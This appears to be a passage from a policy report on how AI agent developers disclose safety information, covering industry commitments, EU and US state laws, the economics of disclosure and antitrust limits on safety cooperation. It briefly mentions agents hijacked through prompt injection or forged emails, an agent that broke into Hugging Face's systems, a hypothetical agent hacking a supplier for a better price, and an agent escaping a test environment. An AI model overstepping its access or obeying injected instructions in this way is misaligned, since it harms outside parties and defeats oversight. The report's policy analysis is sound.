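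Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord, which makes this worry more serious because Meta would be interpreting obligations it helped write. But his involvement doesn't prove that the terms are weak. The external auditor and the board committee could both cause problems for Meta if they do their jobs.

Publishing more would address several of these objections while keeping the flexibility that supporters value. Each signatory could publish its internal standards, the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, and a summary of the failures found and whether the company had fixed them. It could also promise to notify any organisation whose systems its agents enter. The companies could do all this by January without waiting for a new law, and any signatory that refused would at least have to explain why.

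### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Who takes part | What they disclose, and to whom | Deadline | Are agents covered? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Safety framework and how they apply it, to the public; more detail to trusted bodies | Framework by February 2025 | Yes, if among the most advanced systems | No penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company for itself | Usually a summary of test results, to the public | The company decides | Depends on the framework | No penalty in the commitment itself |
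| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, to other members | No public deadline | Partly, through the models they use | No public penalty |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that choose to | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities, to the government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Only through the model | No penalty for declining |
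| The Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI) | Reports on controls, to a board committee; a roadmap, which they must announce | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; committee to aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Yes in effect, through the clause on hacking | "Morally binding" only |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors, but no signatories | Nothing specific | None | Only in general terms | No enforcement |

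## What the law requires developers to disclose

Unlike voluntary commitments, disclosure laws can carry fines for companies that break them. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) already bind the largest model developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in these laws fall on companies that train models, so a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model may have to tell the public almost nothing about the agent.

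### What model developers owe under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models", such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation that the EU AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

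The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its press release (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves the form of a safety report fairly open. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a model report when they release a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its expected uses, gives test results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official who reads five full records of an agent's actions may notice problems that don't show up in a score, such as a lenient grader or a broken tool.

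The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, without sensitive details, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare two developers' agent tests closely, while customers can't. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

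Companies that build on a model are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Act's minimum list includes the licence, acceptable uses, input formats and the technical means of integration, but not safety test results. OpenAI could, for example, tell HubSpot how much text a model accepts without saying how often prompt injection succeeds. HubSpot could argue that a weakness to prompt injection is a "limitation", but OpenAI might satisfy the duty by describing the weakness in a sentence, without giving a success rate.

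### The duty to people who deal with an AI

Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The systems must also put a machine-readable mark on content they generate, with some exceptions. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark.

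CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* describes the first duty as informing users. The Act's wording, "natural persons concerned", is broader. It includes a hotel clerk who receives an email from an AI booking agent that somebody else is using. The clerk learns only that the sender is an AI, not which company made it or how to complain. If the agent only fills in a form on the hotel's website, the duty probably doesn't apply, because no person is interacting directly with the agent.

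### How far the AI Act reaches agents

The Act never mentions agents. The European Commission's official position, stated in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, is that agents aren't a separate category and that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for models apply to the model inside the agent, and the rules for AI systems apply to the whole product.

The Act's fullest duties to disclose information about a product apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Suppliers of these systems must give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, resistance to attack, foreseeable risks, human oversight and logs. These instructions would cover much of what a common safety report should contain. Suppliers must also register most high-risk systems in an EU database.

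The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

Even after 2027, whether an agent is classified as high-risk will depend more on its use than on its autonomy. An agent that moves money between a company's accounts without supervision could fall outside the high-risk category, while a simple tool that ranks job applicants falls inside it. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, clarify existing duties without adding any (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026).

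General-purpose agents are a hard case because customers decide how to use them. Suppose a business buys an office agent and sets it to reject job applicants. Under the Act, the business can become the legal supplier of a high-risk system, with all of a supplier's duties. The original developer must then help by providing information, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the terms of service could leave the business responsible for describing a system it can't inspect.

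*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) stresses that companies have duties under EU data protection and product security law as well as the AI Act. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes these duties as layered and overlapping, and warns that agents blur the clearly defined roles that liability rules usually assume.

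### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore count as having systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model under SB 53. The law calls a company that trains a frontier model a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

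Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models internally. The law sets few minimum standards for these, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. A developer can weaken its framework, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law thus makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives developers' lawyers a reason to make them vague.

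When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must explain the type of redaction and keep the full version for five years.

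None of these items requires developers to describe an agent's tools, permissions, approval steps or logs. The disclosure rules cover prompt injection only if it could contribute to deaths or damage on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. A developer could complete the whole process without disclosing that attackers often hijack its browser agent to steal small sums.

California's SB 53 covers internal agents better than the EU's rules do. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries would be the natural place to discuss agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but they are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

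The law also protects employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such duties who notices that a test environment has an open internet connection may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

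Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%, so the publicity may matter more than the fine. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

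California has since gone further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering new safety rules, which revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. In September he also signed two bills on outside audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It could consider whether computing power is still the right test for agents, whose abilities also depend on their tools.

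### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The earlier version applied to models that cost over $100 million in computing to train. The final version drops this cost threshold and uses California's two tiers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains.

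New York's requirements are also close to California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers must report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state didn't copy California's whistleblower rules, so employees in New York depend on general employment law.

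New York's main addition is a regulator. The Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to specify what a framework or report should contain, which would bring New York closer to a common reporting standard than California, where each developer mostly chooses its own format.

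Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, signed by Governor JB Pritzker. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on the other two. SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

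As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to publish safety reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It developed one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee.

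The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office shows how the bill compares with the state laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Bill |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
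| What large developers publish | Framework and release report | Framework and release report | Framework, release report and redacted yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty for disclosure failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the bill's penalty is daily, a large developer that published its framework 30 days late would risk $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill would also require companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending to give a licensed outside body continuing access to their unredacted records.

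In return, the July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the ban appears to cover existing laws too, despite the word "new". On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

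Whether SB 53 survived could then depend on how courts compared it with the federal act, so a bill meant to end disputes over fifty sets of state rules could start new ones. If courts compared whole laws, the federal act might look stronger because of its audits and daily fines. If they compared individual duties, California could probably keep its requirement for regular summaries of internal risk, unless the final act required the same.

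The administration has also tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
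- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws by implication.

None of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws, which is generally right. An executive order can direct federal lawsuits and funding, but a state law stays in force until Congress or a court overrides it. Still, the pressure has affected state legislation. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died after the administration called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

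Developers should plan to follow the state laws now. Once Democrats take over the House in January, Congress will be less likely to pass a federal law that blocks stronger state rules.

### China and South Korea

China's disclosure rules focus on content and require companies to report mainly to the government. The Future of Life Institute notes that the country's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to remove unlawful material, correct their models and report to the authorities. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover an agent that a developer uses only internally. The Institute also notes that the reporting rules aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks.

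South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the government. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

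### What a 20-person company would have to disclose

Larkspur is a hypothetical company with 20 employees and $4 million in revenue. It sells an agent that runs purchasing for restaurants. The agent emails suppliers, negotiates prices and pays invoices, and the restaurant's owner only reads a log afterwards. Larkspur wrote the scaffold but rents the model from a large developer. Its customers are in California, New York and Germany.

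| Duty | Does it apply? | What Larkspur discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation and model report | No, because Larkspur doesn't supply the model | Nothing | Nobody |
| EU notice of AI | Yes | That an AI is writing | Suppliers' staff, and restaurant staff who deal with the agent |
| EU mark on generated content | Probably | A machine-readable mark | Anyone with the means to detect it |
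| EU high-risk rules | No, because buying food isn't a listed use | Nothing | Nobody |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No, because Larkspur hasn't trained a frontier model | Nothing | Nobody |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Breaches of personal data it handles for customers | The restaurants, which may have to tell authorities and the people affected |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes if customers install the software, less clearly if it runs only online | Weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Cybersecurity authorities and affected users |
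| US consumer protection law | Yes | No set list, but its claims must not mislead | Customers |

No law in this table requires Larkspur to run a safety evaluation or publish one. A restaurant owner could buy the agent without learning how often it accepts fake invoices, whether anyone can require approval for large payments, or how to stop the agent. The owner can at least demand answers before signing a contract, but a supplier who loses money because the agent followed instructions in a forged email has no contract with Larkspur and so no such opportunity.

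The model developer's disclosures provide only part of the missing information. The developer may have published a detailed system card and given Larkspur the information that EU law requires. But it hasn't tested Larkspur's scaffold, and Feng, Xiong and colleagues found that one model failed far more often in one scaffold than in another.

SB 53 would still not apply to Larkspur if its revenue grew to $600 million, because revenue only determines which frontier developers count as large. Retraining the model on restaurant invoices would probably not change Larkspur's legal position either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is over 3 × 10²⁵, far more than a company of this size could afford.

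A change of use would affect Larkspur's duties much more. If Larkspur sold the agent to a restaurant chain for choosing which cooks to interview, it would have to give the chain detailed instructions and meet the other high-risk duties from December 2027. Yet the new use wouldn't make the agent any more likely to follow instructions in a forged email.

Suppose, finally, that the agent breaks into a supplier's ordering system to get a lower price. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE would require Larkspur to tell anyone. The model developer might have duties if the harm were grave enough, but only once it knew what had happened. Signatories of the EU Code have to offer companies such as Larkspur a channel for reporting incidents, but the Code doesn't require Larkspur to use it.

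### Whether agents need a law of their own

One answer to the Larkspur case is that the law is working as intended. In its March framework, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House asks Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to rely on existing bodies with expertise in each sector. Bank regulators already know what a payment error costs, and medical regulators know what evidence a hospital needs. Fraud, negligence and false advertising are unlawful whether or not an agent is involved. A law for agents would also have to define them, and companies could redesign products to stay just outside the definition.

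The table gives this view some support. Only product security law would require Larkspur to warn users about a weakness attackers are exploiting, and that law applies whether or not anyone calls the product an agent. A second set of forms would also burden small companies, especially if California, New York and the EU each wrote their own.

Existing law works best, however, when someone knows that harm has happened and who caused it. The supplier with the forged email might never find out that an agent was involved. Consumer law can punish Larkspur for saying its agent is secure when it isn't, but a company that says nothing about security usually avoids punishment. Sector regulators don't help much with an agent that works across sectors, such as one that buys vegetables and books repairs. None of these laws gives buyers test results to compare before choosing an agent.

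The strongest case for new law is therefore for a narrow disclosure duty rather than a separate code covering everything an agent might do wrong. Existing sector and consumer law could still determine which harms are unlawful. The new duty could apply to any company that sells an agent able to spend money, send messages or change outside systems without approval. These powers are easier to check than a model's training compute and more relevant to what Larkspur's agent can do to a supplier. The company would disclose the agent's permissions, approval settings and known failures, along with test results or a statement that it hadn't tested the agent.

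A rule like this would take some staff time, but Larkspur wouldn't need to build a laboratory. It could admit that it had run few tests, and restaurants could decide whether the lower price was worth it. The rule would help suppliers less because they don't choose the agent, so they would also need a right to hear from Larkspur when its agent enters their systems or misdirects their money. Legislators could test the idea on businesses' own agents first, since SB 53 and the AI Act both show how much harder it is to regulate agents that a developer never sells.

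## Why competing developers adopt or resist a common standard

A company may want to publish its safety tests even if no law requires it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument for this in separate papers in 1981. They reasoned that buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst gains by revealing the quality of its product.

Suppose five companies sell similar agents, which attackers hijack in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of attempts on the same test. Buyers know these five rates but not which agent has which. If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average, 3%, from each. The companies at 1% and 2% look better if they publish, so they do. Buyers then expect 4% from the silent three, so the company at 3% has a reason to publish too. The company at 4% follows, because buyers would otherwise expect 4.5% from it. The last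 company may as well publish, since buyers can work out that its rate is 5%.

In practice, developers haven't behaved this way. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of the safety fields in the AI Agent Index. The argument assumes that outsiders can check claims, that disclosure places little burden on developers, and that buyers notice when a developer withholds information and can interpret the omission. Each assumption is only partly true of agents.

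### Why silence often goes unpunished

In Grossman's model, a seller can stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because someone can check. But a restaurant owner buying an agent can't rerun the developer's prompt-injection test. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that consumers can't evaluate aviation software either, and the researchers expect complex AI to be just as hard to judge. A developer can also mislead without lying, by publishing a true score from an easy test. Outsiders can attack agents that are on sale and report what they find, but so far they have tested only some products.

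Disclosure takes little extra work for a developer that has already run its tests, since it only needs to write them up. The larger harms come after publication. Published weaknesses can help attackers, give plaintiffs evidence and frighten customers who misread them. If these harms hurt each of the five companies as much as a 0.75-point rise in the rate buyers expect, the three best companies would still publish. The company at 4% would not, because publishing would lower the rate buyers expect from it by only half a point. Without its results, buyers could no longer tell the two worst agents apart.

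Buyers also have to notice when a developer hasn't disclosed a result. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021. Players with bad results tended to withhold them, and the players guessing those results weren't suspicious enough when a result was withheld. Buyers of AI agents have a harder task, because a silent developer may never have run the test. In the 1981 argument, sellers know the quality of their own products, but a developer that fears a bad result can avoid having one by not testing.

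Even alert buyers would mostly ask about harm to themselves. Hugging Face was not a customer for the OpenAI models that broke into its systems, so it could not put pressure on OpenAI by withholding a purchase. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm to outsiders.

A common standard could make the 1981 argument apply better. Outside checks would make claims more credible, a shared template would reduce the work of disclosure, and a blank under a required heading would be easy to see. If "not tested" were a permitted entry, buyers could also tell developers that haven't tested their agents from those that are withholding results. But each company's decision to adopt the standard depends partly on what its rivals do.

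### A game between two developers

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to publish full results under a common standard. If both do, customers trust agents more and each company gains 3. If neither does, each gets 0. A company that discloses alone gets −2, because customers see its failures but not its rival's. The outcome depends on how much a company earns by withholding its results while its rival publishes.

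| Company's choice | Payoff if the rival discloses | Payoff if the rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 3 | −2 |
| Withhold, if a lone holdout earns 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold, if a lone holdout earns 2 | 2 | 0 |

When a lone holdout earns 4, each company does better by withholding, whatever the other does. If its rival discloses, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if its rival withholds, it gets 0 instead of −2. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would disclose would still withhold.

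If a lone holdout earns 2, a company does better by disclosing when its rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival discloses. Disclosure is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and withholding is worth 2*p*, so disclosure is better when *p* is above two thirds. Two companies that were each 60% sure the other would disclose would both withhold, even though neither wanted to take advantage of the other.

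Askell and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to responsible AI development in general. They find that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from cooperating together, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by holding out, or lose more when nobody cooperates. For example, if a lone discloser lost 1 instead of 2, and a lone holdout still earned 2, the trust needed would fall from 67% to 50%.

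A large enough penalty can make disclosure worthwhile even for a company that doesn't trust its rival. When a lone holdout earns 4, a fine of more than 2 for withholding would make disclosure the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine between 1 and 2 would make disclosure worthwhile only for a company that was confident enough that its rival would disclose too. Askell and colleagues note that the US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

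Companies also face the same rivals at every release. A company that withholds once to earn 4 instead of 3 gains 1, but it loses 3 on every later release if its rival responds by never disclosing again. Withholding then brings no net gain as long as the company gives each release at least a quarter of the weight of the one before. A company that expected a single breakthrough to settle the market might not care about later releases. The threat of retaliation also works only if the rival can tell that the company has stopped cooperating, and a company that publishes only its flattering results may look cooperative. Askell and colleagues admit that real agreements often lack a clear line between keeping and breaking them.

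### Which facts decide the outcome

A developer that rejects a common standard and reports nothing gains if customers choose it over one that reports failures, but not if large customers refuse to buy without a report. It may also save time by skipping tests, which matters most when being first is valuable and rivals are close together. Askell and colleagues caution that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better.

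Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't compete by cutting safety. The most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. Agent developers face weaker versions of these pressures, and a standard alone wouldn't make them as strong as those on drug companies.

Disclosing alone seems to hurt some companies more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have published agent tests that most developers don't, and have done so for several releases, which suggests that they lose less than the −2 in the example. An unknown company with worse results could lose its only large customer by disclosing them. The leaders' willingness to disclose is therefore weak evidence that other developers will do the same.

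Companies may also suffer from one another's failures. After the summer's incidents, California ordered new safety rules that could affect the whole industry. A company that expects its rivals' accidents to hurt it has more reason to want those rivals to test their agents, and to accept a standard that also applies to itself.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies have written this logic into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its use of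 such safeguards might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a framework that had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without collective action. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic thus promised to disclose more while making fewer unconditional promises of restraint, which suggests that disclosure is much less of a burden for it than stopping training would be.

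The argument for clauses like these is that a careful company can lose its customers to a careless one without making anyone safer. But the clauses could lead each company to lower its safeguards because it believes the others have. Askell and colleagues warn that such distrust can reinforce itself. OpenAI's conditions partly address this risk, but OpenAI decides whether they have been met. Outsiders could check its decision only if they knew what safeguards its rival used, so these clauses make comparable public reports more valuable.

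A company can also promise to adopt a standard if its rivals do. In June 2026 Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies competition between AI companies, drew attention to Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow or pause development if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), he contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would. A company could make a similar conditional promise about disclosure, agreeing to publish its full agent tests once two named rivals did, so that it would not have to disclose alone.

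### What customers, insurers and courts reward

Business customers can get developers to provide documents by asking for them. Many companies that sell office agents advertise SOC 2 reports on data security, partly because corporate buyers expect them, but few publish prompt-injection results. This suggests that developers respond to purchasing checklists, and that few checklists include agent safety tests yet. A bank or hospital could change this by refusing to sign a contract without a completed common report. A restaurant buying one subscription lacks that power, but it would benefit if the bank insisted that the report be public.

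Insurers have an interest in test results because they pay for failures. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, began offering them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business with such a clause in its policy must carry the risk itself or buy special cover, and the insurer selling that cover can require tests first. AIUC already combines insurance for agents with certification. However, insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk, and little reason to publish what they learn about a customer. Insurance could therefore lead to much more testing without the results becoming public.

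Lawsuits give developers reasons both to adopt a disclosure standard and to resist one. A developer that warned customers about a failure is in a better position in court if one of them ignores the warning, and a developer that hid the failure may have to give the plaintiff its test results anyway. But plaintiffs can also use what a developer publishes against it. In October 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, amended their lawsuit against OpenAI, citing changes in the company's published rules for its models as evidence that it had weakened its protections.

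After cases like this, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish vague rules, or even to run fewer tests, since a court can't order a company to hand over results that don't exist. A standard that required certain tests would remove much of this advantage. It could also help honest developers in court, because a jury would see that every developer reports failures and that reporting one isn't an unusual admission of guilt.

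### Why agreeing on tests differs from agreeing to wait

Some companies argue that antitrust law prevents them from working together on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them.

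An agreement on test methods leaves each company free to decide what to sell, when to release it and how much to charge. It can increase competition by making agents easier for customers to compare. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that courts should ordinarily judge coordination on standards and safety tests under the rule of reason. By contrast, an agreement to delay a product deprives customers of something they could have bought, so a court might treat it as a limit on output.

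| What rivals do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to publish its results | Very low | There is no agreement |
| They agree on test methods and report headings | Usually low | Each still decides what to sell and when |
| They exchange release plans or prices | Higher | This could help them to stop competing |
| They agree not to sell agents that fail a test | High | The agreement keeps products off the market |
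| They agree to pause development | Highest | A court may condemn it automatically |

The riskier arrangements are hard to make both lawful and effective. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but the others may then keep working. A contract between the companies carries much more risk. In a middle version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still hold back another's product. Felstead observes that the commitments, notices and checks that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

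A safety justification may not make such an agreement legal. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and claims by state attorneys general.

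Agreements on test methods can also break antitrust law if companies use them to shut out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later refused to exempt the steel conduit makers from antitrust law. The equivalent for agents might be a test that only a closed model could pass, written by companies that sell closed models.

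Companies that discuss the pace of development can face antitrust suits. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged victims are paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements.

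Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that they showed intent by going ahead anyway.

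These are allegations, and companies can work together without agreeing to slow down. But the lawsuit gives them a reason to keep projects on test methods separate from any discussion of release dates. For example, a company could send its testing engineers to a standards meeting with written instructions not to discuss unreleased products.

### Whether companies need an antitrust exemption

Companies already have some antitrust protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for qualifying joint research and, since 2004, for standards organisations. Those that notify the government can avoid triple damages. The 2004 protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part, which limits its value. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned project.

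Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these routes are too slow and formal for urgent security work, because an opinion often takes months. Staff at some leading developers say their lawyers' antitrust fears are a central reason the companies don't collaborate more. The agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

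Delay matters less for a common test, which takes months to write anyway. Other evidence suggests that antitrust law allows some joint safety work. In its *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) while complying with antitrust law. They have been more cautious about "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been conservative in discussing how to identify distillation campaigns and had not discussed how to counter them. Joint action against a rival is closer to what antitrust law forbids than sharing a list of weaknesses.

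Congress is considering a bill that would protect more of this work, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in July, with matching sponsors in the House. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Just Security, whose contributors gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, explains the conditions:

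- A company must prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.
- It must limit other uses of any information or help it receives.
- It must notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay.
- The department can still ask a court to stop conduct that would probably make the risk worse.

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would give companies stronger protection by declaring that qualifying cooperation doesn't violate antitrust law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in draft defence legislation earlier in the year.

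The Schiff-Banks bill would do less for a common agent report than its title suggests. Under the bill, two developers could share the details of an agent's escape from a test environment, because the escape concerns their ability to oversee AI. They would have a weaker claim to protection if they designed a shared test of whether hotel-booking agents obey forged emails, because most of the harm from such emails is too small to be on the bill's list of harms. They might also want the test to reassure customers, in which case safety wouldn't be their only purpose.

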